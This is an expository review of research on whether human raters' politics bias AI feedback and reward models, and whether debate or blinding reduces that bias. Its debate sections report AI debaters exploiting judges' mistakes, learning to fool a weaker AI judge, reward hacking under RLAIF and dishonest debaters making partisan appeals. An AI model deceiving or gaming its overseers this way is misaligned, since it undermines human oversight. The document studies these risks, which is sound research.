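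Written guidelines also help, by leaving raters less to decide. NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3 required raters to score each answer on five qualities, including correctness, and to justify their preference in writing. Raters could also search the web to check facts. Such rules should raise q relative to b on factual questions. Suppose a rule about misreported findings raised q from 1 to 2 in the rifle-ban example and left b at 1.5. Then 62% of the ban's supporters would choose the accurate answer, and it would rank higher with any mix of supporters and opponents.

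Raters tend to explain their choices in the guidelines' terms. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset, reports that 90.1% of raters' written reasons cited qualities close to those in the guidelines, while only 1.4% cited sycophantic ones, such as similarity to the prompt. The team attributes this to its guidance. However, a rater who picks the inaccurate answer because it "gives more background" has also given a reason that fits the guidelines. A rule that requires raters to look up the study's result and mark down any answer that misstates it would be much harder to get around.

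## Do raters' politics show up in AI feedback?

Raters with different politics score the same AI output differently, and models trained on their ratings reproduce some of the difference. The differences measured so far are modest, and they are hard to call errors because the researchers who recorded raters' politics mostly asked questions with no correct answer, such as whether a reply shows emotional awareness.

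### How liberals and conservatives rated the same replies

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that traced how ratings affected the models trained on them. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and asked each to rate five chatbot replies to prompts about gender. One prompt asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", and the reply accepted the insult and tried to explain it. The raters scored each reply on a five-point scale for toxicity, stereotyping, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total.

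Conservatives gave replies higher scores than liberals did for sensitivity and for emotional awareness, meaning how well a reply identified and considered the user's emotions. Ali and colleagues report a 27% difference in emotional awareness, but this is a difference in odds. If half of liberals agreed that a reply was emotionally aware, about 56% of otherwise similar conservatives would agree, a gap of 6 percentage points. The evidence for this difference is only moderate (p = 0.01, for one of five qualities tested).

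Raters' politics made no clear difference to their ratings of toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher toxicity score were 0.94 times those of liberals, and the published figures are compatible with a ratio from about 0.8 to 1.1. Gender mattered more for toxicity, as men's odds of giving a higher score were 18% lower than women's.

The toxicity result is a little surprising, because Sap and colleagues reported in 2022 that raters' politics were associated with how they labelled toxic language. Ali and colleagues gave their raters a definition of toxicity, which may have reduced the influence of politics. They also used a model without safety training to write the replies, so some were vicious enough that raters of any politics would call them toxic.

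People with the same politics also disagreed a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives. Across all five qualities, people who rated the same reply gave it different scores about 85% of the time. So a developer who knew a rater's politics would know little about how that person would score a particular reply.

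Conservatives in the experiment gave higher ratings for emotional awareness on average, but this doesn't show partisan bias. Ali and colleagues report only the average difference, though their data could support a better test. They had told the model to write some replies as a Republican voter and others with a focus on promoting equality. If conservatives' higher ratings were concentrated on the Republican replies, that would look like partisan bias.

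A tendency to score every answer higher would do no harm if raters were choosing between two answers, because a conservative who gives both an extra half point still prefers the same one.

### Models trained on each side's ratings

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train two versions of each of seven small open-weight models, one on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness and the other on the same number of conservatives' ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged whether the models' replies were emotionally aware. The versions trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on average (p = 0.010), or about five more emotionally aware replies in every hundred.

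This difference is fairly large for this experiment. Training on the whole group's emotional awareness ratings improved the score by 0.083 over no training, and the choice of raters changed the score by more than half that amount.

The direction of the difference is odd, since conservatives had given the higher ratings. Perhaps liberals were stricter and their scores separated good replies from bad ones more clearly. Or GPT-4o-mini may score emotional awareness more as liberals do, in which case the result partly reflects the choice of grader. The researchers checked GPT-4o-mini against two human experts on 50 replies and found 85% agreement, but this can't rule out a lean that the experts shared.

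Some evidence for such a lean comes from a different task. In *Hope vs. Hate*, Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) studied 3,750 YouTube comments on cable news videos about LGBTQ+ issues. One Democrat, one Republican and one independent labelled each comment as positive, negative or neutral towards the LGBTQ+ community, or as irrelevant to it. Without training on the task, GPT-4o-mini matched the Democrat's label 59.6% of the time and the Republican's 55.2% of the time. Two other models showed similar gaps.

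Pofcher and colleagues also trained a separate copy of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, on each political group's labels. They then ran all three copies on 150,000 new comments. The table shows agreement on Cohen's kappa, which is also 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Groups compared | Human raters | Models trained on their labels |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and independents | 0.48 | 0.67 |
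| Democrats and Republicans | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Republicans and independents | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The models agreed with one another more than the people had, probably because training averages out the quirks of individual raters. But the political difference remained, and the Republican model stood apart from the other two by about 0.10 on this scale, compared with 0.07 or 0.08 among the human raters. The two columns use different comments, so this doesn't show that training widened the gap.

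Even so, the political gap is small compared with the disagreement unrelated to party. Agreement was highest between Democrats and independents, at only 0.48. Agreement between raters who identified as LGBTQ+ and other raters was 0.45, so on this topic party made slightly more difference than belonging to the community under discussion.

This study comes closer than the first to showing that raters made errors, because they had to say what attitude a comment expressed, not whether they shared it. One comment used the slogan "GO WOKE GO BROKE" against a brewer and said the company deserved it. The Republican rater labelled it positive, and the other two labelled it negative. The Republican seems to have judged whether the comment was a good one instead of what attitude it expressed.

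In another, less clear example, a Republican rater gave a negative label to a comment that thanked someone for a story about how badly trans people are treated. The rater could have been hostile, or could have honestly taken "negative" to describe a grim story. Pofcher and colleagues picked both comments to illustrate political disagreement, so we can't tell how common such labels are. We also can't count how often each group was wrong without an independent set of correct labels.

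The models in this study sort comments rather than write answers. The results show that raters' politics can pass from labels into a model, but the effect might be larger or smaller in a chatbot trained on preferences.

### What happens when developers keep the disagreement

Pofcher and colleagues trained their main model on the label most raters chose, as many researchers do. In their data, Democrats and independents agreed with each other more often than either agreed with Republicans, so the Republican rater was more likely to be outvoted.

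Ali and colleagues compared majority voting with four alternatives. Each time, they trained the models on toxicity ratings and measured how far the toxicity of the models' replies fell, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| Keep one rater's score | 0.146 |
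| Keep only unanimous items | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Some of this advantage may come from having more data. Each reply had about three ratings, so keeping them all gives about three times as many to learn from, while the unanimity rule discards most replies. But averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves only one score per reply, as majority voting does. An average also reflects dissenting ratings. If three raters give scores of 4, 4 and 1, the majority score is 4 and the average is 3.

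Toxicity also fell more with finer rating scales. It fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with a yes-or-no rating, so the reduction was about 22% larger with five points than with yes-or-no. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original scores. The yes-or-no version left out neutral ratings, so it too had less data.

These results are evidence against agreement filters like NVIDIA's. But the researchers pooled raters of all political views and measured only toxicity, so the results don't show that keeping disagreement reduces partisan bias. If members of one party tend to get a factual question wrong, a developer who keeps every rating will leave their mistakes in the data.

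### Do both parties see the same slant?

If group loyalty alone determined how people judged AI answers, Republicans would call a neutral answer left-leaning and Democrats would call the same answer right-leaning. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected the data to check this in a study much larger than the two rating experiments.

Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes how researchers put questions on 30 political topics to 24 language models, then showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans. The participants made 180,126 judgments of political slant, about 18 each. The models weren't named, so participants' opinions of Elon Musk or OpenAI couldn't influence their judgments unless they recognised a model's style.

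*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. On 18 of the 30 questions, people thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but the two groups mostly agreed on its direction.

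This is good evidence that perceptions of slant are not only a matter of loyalty, because Democrats had no partisan reason to describe answers as favouring their own side. Loyalty may still have played a part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Republicans place a model 3 points left of centre on some scale and Democrats place it 1 point left. This could be a shared perception of 2 points, which party loyalty or honest differences in outlook shift by 1 point in either direction. The company counts of eight and seven don't measure the size of that shift, because a company counts the same whether people saw a slight slant or an extreme one.

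Hall's post *AI’s Political Architecture* describes a later round of the study, covering major models released by late summer 2025. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did in each of five models, and Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five. The party gap is easier to see here than in the company counts. Both rounds are now old for this field, and chatbots may have grown less alike. Six chatbots handled political questions very differently from one another in a newer test, reported by Vivek (2026) in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*.

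The later round also asked people how good the answers were, which is closer to what a rater does. Republicans and Democrats each gave higher marks than the other to answers that leaned towards their own party. Ali and colleagues didn't test for this pattern of partisan bias. However, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest marks to answers without a slant. If raters behave like this, both parties' ratings would push a model towards neutral answers, though the parties would disagree about which slanted answer is second best.

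This result is encouraging, but it may overstate how much the participants value neutrality, because people may find it hard to notice a slant they agree with. If a Democrat reads a mildly left-wing answer, likes it and calls it unslanted, the high rating looks like a preference for neutrality. How much this matters depends on whether the researchers sorted the answers by each person's own judgment of slant or by the average judgment of everyone who rated them.

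When the researchers briefly instructed the models to be neutral, the answers seemed less slanted, particularly to Republicans, and people also preferred them. The neutral answers used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty included strong arguments from both sides and a statement that there was no widespread consensus.

That is a reasonable way to answer a question about the death penalty, which depends largely on values. But raters who also favor balance on questions of fact could reward bad answers. Hall gives an example from February 2024, when someone asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society, and Gemini said it was up to the individual to decide. Few raters would reward an answer that silly, but they might well reward a chatbot for treating a settled finding about vaccines or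 crime as an open debate.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall chose contested questions on which, as Hall puts it, "there is no ground truth", so their participants couldn't be right or wrong about the facts. Hall told Harrison that the team planned to repeat the exercise on issues where the facts are clear, and that he thought people might see a plain statement of fact as biased. That experiment would be a much better test of whether loyalty corrupts feedback.

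### A slanted reward model without partisan raters

Many people see a left lean in chatbots, and left-leaning raters are one possible cause. Developers fit reward models directly to raters' choices, so raters' politics could show up in those models. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) found a left lean in reward models, but its second experiment shows why that lean is weak evidence about raters.

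The researchers first used an AI model to write 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair contained a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. They then used three public reward models, all trained on ordinary human preferences, to score the statements. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The lean was stronger in the larger models, although these had also been trained on different data.

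In the second experiment, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four collections of facts: science questions, claims based on Wikipedia, questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and 4,000 obvious truths and falsehoods written by AI. They found political content in 2% or less of each collection and removed it. They trained models of three sizes on each collection, and 11 of the 12 resulting models still favoured the left-leaning statements.

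The raters' political preferences can't explain this lean, because the new reward models weren't trained on people's choices between political answers. Their training data covered subjects such as basic science. Fulay and colleagues considered whether the true statements might share a stylistic feature with left-leaning ones, such as using "not" less often. They tested this with a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean on the AI-written facts but not on the other three collections, so style doesn't explain most of the result. They did not determine the cause.

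One possible explanation is that developers build a reward model from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text, much of it political. If that text often states left-wing positions on climate in the language of science textbooks, a reward model that learns to favour textbook science may favour those positions too. Some left-leaning statements may also have scored higher because they were more accurate, since many of the pairs mixed facts with values. And the AI that wrote the pairs may have made the left-wing case more persuasively.

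The results by topic fit a mixture of causes. The left lean was strong on climate change in the ordinary reward models and on labour unions in those trained on facts. Both kinds of model scored right-leaning statements higher on taxation. The models trained on facts also did so on the death penalty, a subject on which science questions are unlikely to teach a correct view.

The lean was numerically about ten times larger in the reward models trained on human preferences, at 0.52 compared with 0.05 in the researchers' statistical analysis. But different reward models score on different scales, so a gap of 0.5 on one can mean the same as a gap of 0.05 on another. The difference therefore doesn't show that raters caused nine tenths of the lean in the models trained on human preferences.

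To measure what raters contribute, researchers have to train the same starting model on different people's ratings and compare the results, so that anything inherited from the starting model is the same on both sides. Ali and colleagues and Pofcher and colleagues did this. Their experiments are therefore much better evidence about raters than the slant of any single reward model, even though the differences they found look less dramatic.

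### Balanced answers from a model that still knows the parties

Training on preferences can also make a model's answers more balanced. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Tam had both versions complete 84 unfinished sentences, some political and some not. Before the training, the model often took a side, though not always the same one. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people". After the training, it described Medicare for All neutrally and offered arguments on both sides of the abortion question.

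Tam also compared how the two versions of the model represent the 84 prompts internally. A language model represents any text it reads as a long list of numbers. Using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, Tam had found a combination of these numbers that separates Republicans' tweets from Democrats'. The prompts' scores on this combination ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 in the earlier version and from −0.01 to 0.39 in the later one. The narrowing is large, but Tam derived the measure from the later version, so scores for the earlier version may not have a clear partisan meaning.

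The training seems to have disconnected the model's knowledge of partisanship from its answers without removing that knowledge. Tam altered the numbers inside both versions to push them towards rhetoric attacking President Biden, then had them complete a sentence about federal diversity programmes. The earlier version called the programmes "a joke", while the later one described them neutrally. But in previous work, Tam had made the later version write more partisan text by pushing it along the whole partisan measure. Tam therefore calls the neutrality real but fragile.

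It is unclear whether raters caused the change. Meta trained this model on example answers, on the best of several answers the model had written, and on preferences using DPO, without reinforcement learning. Any of these steps could have taught it to present both sides, and so could Meta's instructions to the people involved. The result fits Hall's finding that people in both parties prefer unslanted answers, but it comes from only one small model, and Meta could have produced the same neutrality with partisan raters and strict guidelines.

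Tam argues that the left lean in many earlier studies may result from their format. Researchers often make a model agree or disagree with a political statement, which prevents it from saying there are arguments on both sides. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar criticism of a widely shared test that limited answers to 30 words. In the post's trials under more realistic conditions, ChatGPT usually presented both sides.

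The answer format probably accounts for some of the measured lean, but not all of it. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall let the models answer in sentences, and people in both parties still saw a slant. Some models took a side without being forced to. For example, one from the Chinese company Alibaba said the United States should abolish the death penalty.

Tam's results also suggest that a neutral answer to an anonymous user is weak evidence that training has removed partisanship. If the model infers which party a user supports, the knowledge it still has could affect its answers again. Tam didn't test this with real conversations, but it would be consistent with the shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel found when users stated their politics.

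## Does debate help judges who already hold a side?

A rater who prefers the answer that fits their side may never hear the best case against it. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, so one of them has to make that case. Suppose a supporter of the rifle ban is inclined to accept the answer that misreports the study. The opposing debater can quote the study's actual result and ask where the claimed drop in shootings appears. A good opponent should make motivated reasoning harder by taking away reasons for the conclusion the rater wants.

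Debate could help by giving judges better information, even if it didn't change their loyalties. The hypothetical judge in the signal detection example accepted 80% of true congenial claims and 60% of true uncongenial ones. If a debate raised that judge's truth sensitivity from 1.1 to 2 without changing either acceptance threshold, those rates would rise to 90% and 76%, and the partisan gap would fall from 20 points to 14.

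But the judge also has to decide which debater argued better, and may find the debater on their side more convincing for the same reasons they found that side's answer attractive. Debaters may learn to exploit this, as Irving and Askell warned. The debater defending the false answer could say that only the gun lobby doubts the ban, which tells the judge whose side the other answer is on without addressing the study.

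### Can a debater win by style?

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a debater's incentive to persuade the judge can conflict with honesty. The researchers had AI systems work together to find the exact point on which they disagreed and examine the evidence on that point. Non-expert AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this procedure and 49.2% with standard debate.

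A debater's style can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read an AI debate about a detective story and say which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early framing meant to stick in the judge's mind. They assigned these tactics to the wrong side as often as to the right one, and verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

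That figure is probably higher than it would be for ordinary debates, because the researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. On the other hand, the judges had no stake in who committed the crime, and they earned a small bonus for getting it right. Partisan judges might be easier to sway on a subject they care about.

None of the tactics appealed to the judge's group. Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias because it is hard to manipulate through text alone. A group appeal would also work differently from jargon, since a line that pleases Democrats may put off Republicans, and the other debater can point out the appeal. Some participants did resist tactics they noticed. Those who correctly identified which side was using a tactic chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But only 88 people did this, and they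 may already have been more careful readers.

Older debate experiments reveal little about judges who already hold a side, because they were designed so that judges wouldn't start with one. In 2023, Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories that the judges hadn't read. In 91% of the debates, the judge's initial confidence in each answer was between 45% and 55%. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancy, but there was no such difference when GPT-4 did the arguing. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also used stories that the judge couldn't see. These experiments showed that debate can inform judges who don't know the answer, which is easier than changing the minds of judges who are already convinced of a wrong one.

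### Judges with opposing beliefs about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to this question. The researchers surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work.

The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. Some concerned public disputes, such as whether hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients. For each claim, a judge first answered true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then questioned either two debaters or one consultant over three rounds and answered again. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It could cite web pages the researchers had collected, including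 misleading ones that supported the false answer. The judges couldn't read those pages.

There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

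Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. Their Brier score, the average squared error of their stated probabilities, improved from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy, in which judges talked to a single adviser, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Answering "50% sure" every time would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. They emphasise how much more accurate judges were after debate than after consultancy, a difference of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the smaller figure could be due to chance (p = 0.2). The difference was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate, so it does not show that debate does more for people whose beliefs are already accurate.

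### Was there any bias to correct?

Sceptical judges were only 2 points less accurate than the other group before the debates, and 4 points less accurate before the consultancies. The gap should have been much larger if beliefs about COVID-19 had caused many mistakes, because the correct answers came from the scientific literature that sceptics distrust. At least on average, then, there were few errors caused by belief for debate to correct.

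One reason may be that many claims gave a sceptic no particular reason to prefer either answer. The set included a claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure, and another about how flight helped bats evolve protection against viruses.

The averages could also hide a bias, as the invented judge's overall score did. Rahman and colleagues sort their results by the judge's beliefs and by whether the consultant agreed with the judge's first answer. To measure partisan bias, they would also need to sort the claims by which side's beliefs the correct answer fits.

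The clearest weakness was that judges deferred to consultants. In 76 consultancy sessions, a mainstream judge began with the right answer and faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one. Only 39.5% of those judges still had the right answer at the end, compared with 60.9% of sceptics in 64 such sessions. When the opposing consultant was right, mainstream judges gave way in 77.5% of sessions and sceptics in 72.1%.

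People who were defending their group's position should have been much harder to persuade. Perhaps most of these first answers were guesses that nobody felt a need to defend. A judge who believes whatever the last adviser said needs a different remedy from one who refuses to listen, and this experiment mostly tested the first kind.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may make mainstream and sceptical judges equally accurate. In consultancy, mainstream judges' odds of being right were 0.70 times the sceptics' odds, while in debate they were 1.10 times. Neither ratio is clearly different from 1, and the test of whether beliefs mattered differently under the two procedures was inconclusive (p = 0.13). Even if the pattern is real, debate would have removed a disadvantage of *mainstream* judges, which isn't what most people mean when they hope debate will overcome bias.

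The comparison between the procedures also has a flaw. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore better than average and had more practice at the task. Their starting accuracy was only slightly higher, so they didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments. Some of the 10-point gap in final accuracy probably comes from this selection. Selection affects the 7-point rise within the debate sessions less, but the experiment had no group of judges who reconsidered their answers without AI.

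Beliefs about COVID-19 are also not the same as party loyalty. The two overlap in the United States, but a person can doubt vaccines without caring which party agrees. The researchers recorded whether judges were liberal, moderate or conservative, and controlled for this when they analysed consultancy. In the debate analysis, they instead controlled for whether the judge lived in a city, a suburb or a rural area, based on their method for choosing variables. They didn't test whether debate narrows a gap between liberals and conservatives.

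### Mistaken beliefs about science

Prior beliefs caused much more error in an October 2026 experiment by Carro, Mester and colleagues, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The researchers chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. They first asked each participant a general question about the topic, for example whether anyone has built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The participant then chose between two specific statements, in this case that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research into such flights and gave up on them. People who think supersonic aircraft never existed will naturally pick the second statement, which is false.

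Each participant judged only one session, so nobody could learn from earlier sessions. The debaters and consultants were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

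People who started with a false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, and people with a true one from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own after correction for the number of tests. If the pattern is real, debate reduced the gap between the groups from 42 percentage points to 26. That is encouraging, but the participants had no reason to be attached to their mistake, since admitting that Concorde existed would not damage anyone's friendships.

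The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is weak evidence that debate helped, since 92 people flipping coins would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The group had also started below 50%, so guessing again at random would have raised its score. The stronger evidence is that 19 of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate (35%) switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right (11%) switched to the wrong one. If they had been guessing again at random, the two rates would have been about equal.

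The same calculation is possible for Rahman and colleagues' judges, using their published accuracy and switching rates:

| Judges | Wrong answers corrected: debate | Wrong answers corrected: consultancy | Right answers lost: debate | Right answers lost: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream on COVID-19 | 43% | 42% | 13% | 36% |
| Sceptical on COVID-19 | 46% | 49% | 17% | 25% |
| Scientific discoveries | 35% | 41% | 11% | 44% |

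Debate's whole advantage over consultancy was that judges kept more of their right answers, presumably because a second debater was there to defend them. Debate corrected no more mistakes than consultancy did, and more than half of the judges who began wrong were still wrong after a debate. This matters for partisan bias because a biased judge starts with the wrong answer when the right one goes against their side, and has to be persuaded to change it.

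Judges who were confident in a wrong answer may be the best stand-in for committed partisans. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who began at least 70% sure of a wrong answer corrected it 33% of the time after debate and 42% after consultancy. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.29), but it gives no sign that debate is especially good at changing confident judges' minds. Carro and colleagues also found somewhat smaller gains among people who began confident, though that difference was inconclusive too.

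Carro and colleagues then put judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but they became more confident. A group of like-minded partisans might do worse, since they could reinforce a mistake they all share.

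### When the AI is usually right

In both experiments the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, but real chatbots are right much more often. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges who knew that the AI was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

In their first study, 192 people each answered four questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question a chatbot whose own answers were right on exactly three of the four. Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. They got 73% of the questions right, compared with 69% for the other half, and the study found no clear benefit from reading the arguments. Both groups would have done about as well or better by copying the chatbot's own answers, which were 75%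 correct.

When the chatbot was wrong, people who had read the arguments for both sides were more accurate than people who hadn't (p < 0.001). In general, they also moved less towards the chatbot's answer. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so another study needs to confirm it. Still, developers would want this result, because a judge of a good model is useful only if they notice its occasional bad answers.

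In the second study, 106 freelancers had more time and better tools to answer 48 questions each. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of AI-written suggestions about what to check. The suggestions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without.

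Participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even in the second wave of participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias arising from a belief that the AI was probably right. Someone checking a wrong answer will usually find that many of its details are true, and may then accept the rest. Ten other people who used only the web, without seeing an AI answer, were right 73% of the time, so seeing GPT-4's answer gave participants little or no advantage.

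Rahman and colleagues' data show how much the choice of comparison matters. Their judges finished with the right answer in 84% of consultancy sessions when the consultant was right and in 37% when it was wrong. Suppose the consultant had been right 75% of the time, like the AI in Recchia and colleagues' studies, and the judges had reacted in the same way. Their accuracy would have been

0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% ≈ 72%

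which is slightly better than the 70% they reached after debate. By this estimate, debate wins only if the single adviser is right less than about 70% of the time. The judges might have trusted a better adviser more, which would change the figure somewhat.

Average accuracy may be the wrong measure to compare on political questions. A chatbot could be right on 90% of factual questions about gun laws and still get the other 10% wrong in the same political direction. Judges who defer to it would be accurate on average but would repeat all of its slanted errors. Debate is more attractive here because someone challenges each wrong answer, but its value depends on whether judges listen to the challenge when the wrong answer favors their own side.

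### AI judges told what to believe

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o act as judge, giving each AI judge a description of one human participant's age, education, religion, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. When the debaters could read this description and adapt to it, the AI judges were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for the people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a description. When the debaters couldn't read it, the figure was 77.3%, so knowing the judge's background didn't help the dishonest debater win more often.

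This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the descriptions didn't make the AI judges decide more like the people described. After debates, AI judges with a description agreed with the human judges' verdicts 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for AI judges without one. An appeal to identity may have no effect on a model that has been told it is a 50-year-old conservative.

The results also vary between models. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. After debate, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false belief and rose slightly, from 91.4% to 93.4%, with a true one. Hearing both sides seemed to entrench the judge. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Carro and colleagues point out that some of this may reflect how each model handles an instruction to play a part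 while remaining open to good arguments. None of these figures should be taken as a prediction of how real partisans would respond.

AI judges are also useful for training debaters, because a human judge can't read thousands of debates a day. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provided the first evidence that models trained through debate exploit an AI judge's mistakes less than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. That judge had to decide whether a final answer was correct and was told to ignore persuasive language. Another project they cite found that debaters trained with a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to fool the judge. We can't tell from either result what debaters would learn from a judge who wants one side to win.

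### The missing experiment

No published debate experiment appears to have measured whether debate reduces partisan bias on questions with a correct answer. Recchia and colleagues used questions about law, surgery and Lojban. Carro and colleagues avoided polarised topics because they often lack an objective answer, and plan to study them separately. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, with AI judges whose assigned personas tended to disagree with the debater. But when a question has no right answer, researchers can measure only who was persuaded.

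Some political questions have checkable answers, such as what the tables used by Stagnaro and colleagues show. A debate experiment could give two AI debaters such a table and have them argue about what it shows, while the judge sees only the parts they quote. For each judge, the researchers would randomly choose one of two versions of the table, with the column headings swapped between them. Among both Democrats and Republicans, the right answer would then be congenial to some judges and uncongenial to others.

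The judges would first state their beliefs about the policy so that the researchers could adjust for them. The researchers would then randomly assign each judge to a debate, a consultancy or a few minutes of thinking alone. In half of the debates, they could also tell the debaters the judge's party, to see whether the dishonest debater starts appealing to it and whether those appeals persuade the judge.

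Debate would succeed here if it narrowed the partisan gap, which is the difference in judges' accuracy between congenial and uncongenial questions. Suppose unaided judges get 75% of congenial questions right and 65% of uncongenial ones. If debate raised these scores to 85% and 75%, judges would be more accurate but just as partisan. Scores of 82% and 78% would mean that debate had removed most of the bias. Average accuracy is 80% in both cases, so they would look the same in the overall figures that debate researchers usually report.

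Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. If judgments are independent and about 70% are correct, researchers would need roughly 2,600 judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting that debate eliminates a 10-point gap seen when people judge alone. They would need about 10,500 to have the same chance of detecting that debate halves the gap. Rahman and colleagues had 896 sessions from 68 people. At their average of 11 minutes a session, 10,500 judgments would take about 1,900 hours and cost roughly $31,000 at the $16 an hour they paid for their screening survey.

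## Do blinding and pay for accuracy reduce the bias?

Debate is meant to help a biased judge by adding an opposing debater. Simpler remedies change what each rater sees, what they earn or the order in which they do the work.

### What a developer can hide

Blinding means hiding information that could bias a judgment and that the judge doesn't need. On a political rating task, a developer could hide four things:

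| What to hide | How it could bias a rater | What may still give it away |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker or party named in the text | The rater reads an ally's words more kindly | The position itself |
| The model that wrote the answer | The rater likes or distrusts the company | A recognisable style |
| The user's politics | The rater rewards answers that side with an ally | Loaded wording in the prompt |
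| Other raters' votes | The rater follows their own side | Conversations outside the task |

Other raters' votes are the easiest information to hide, because a rater never needs them. Hiding the user's politics makes pandering harder to notice. If a developer deletes "As a conservative Republican" from the start of a prompt, a Republican rater can't reward the answer for siding with a fellow Republican, but also can't tell that it panders to the user.

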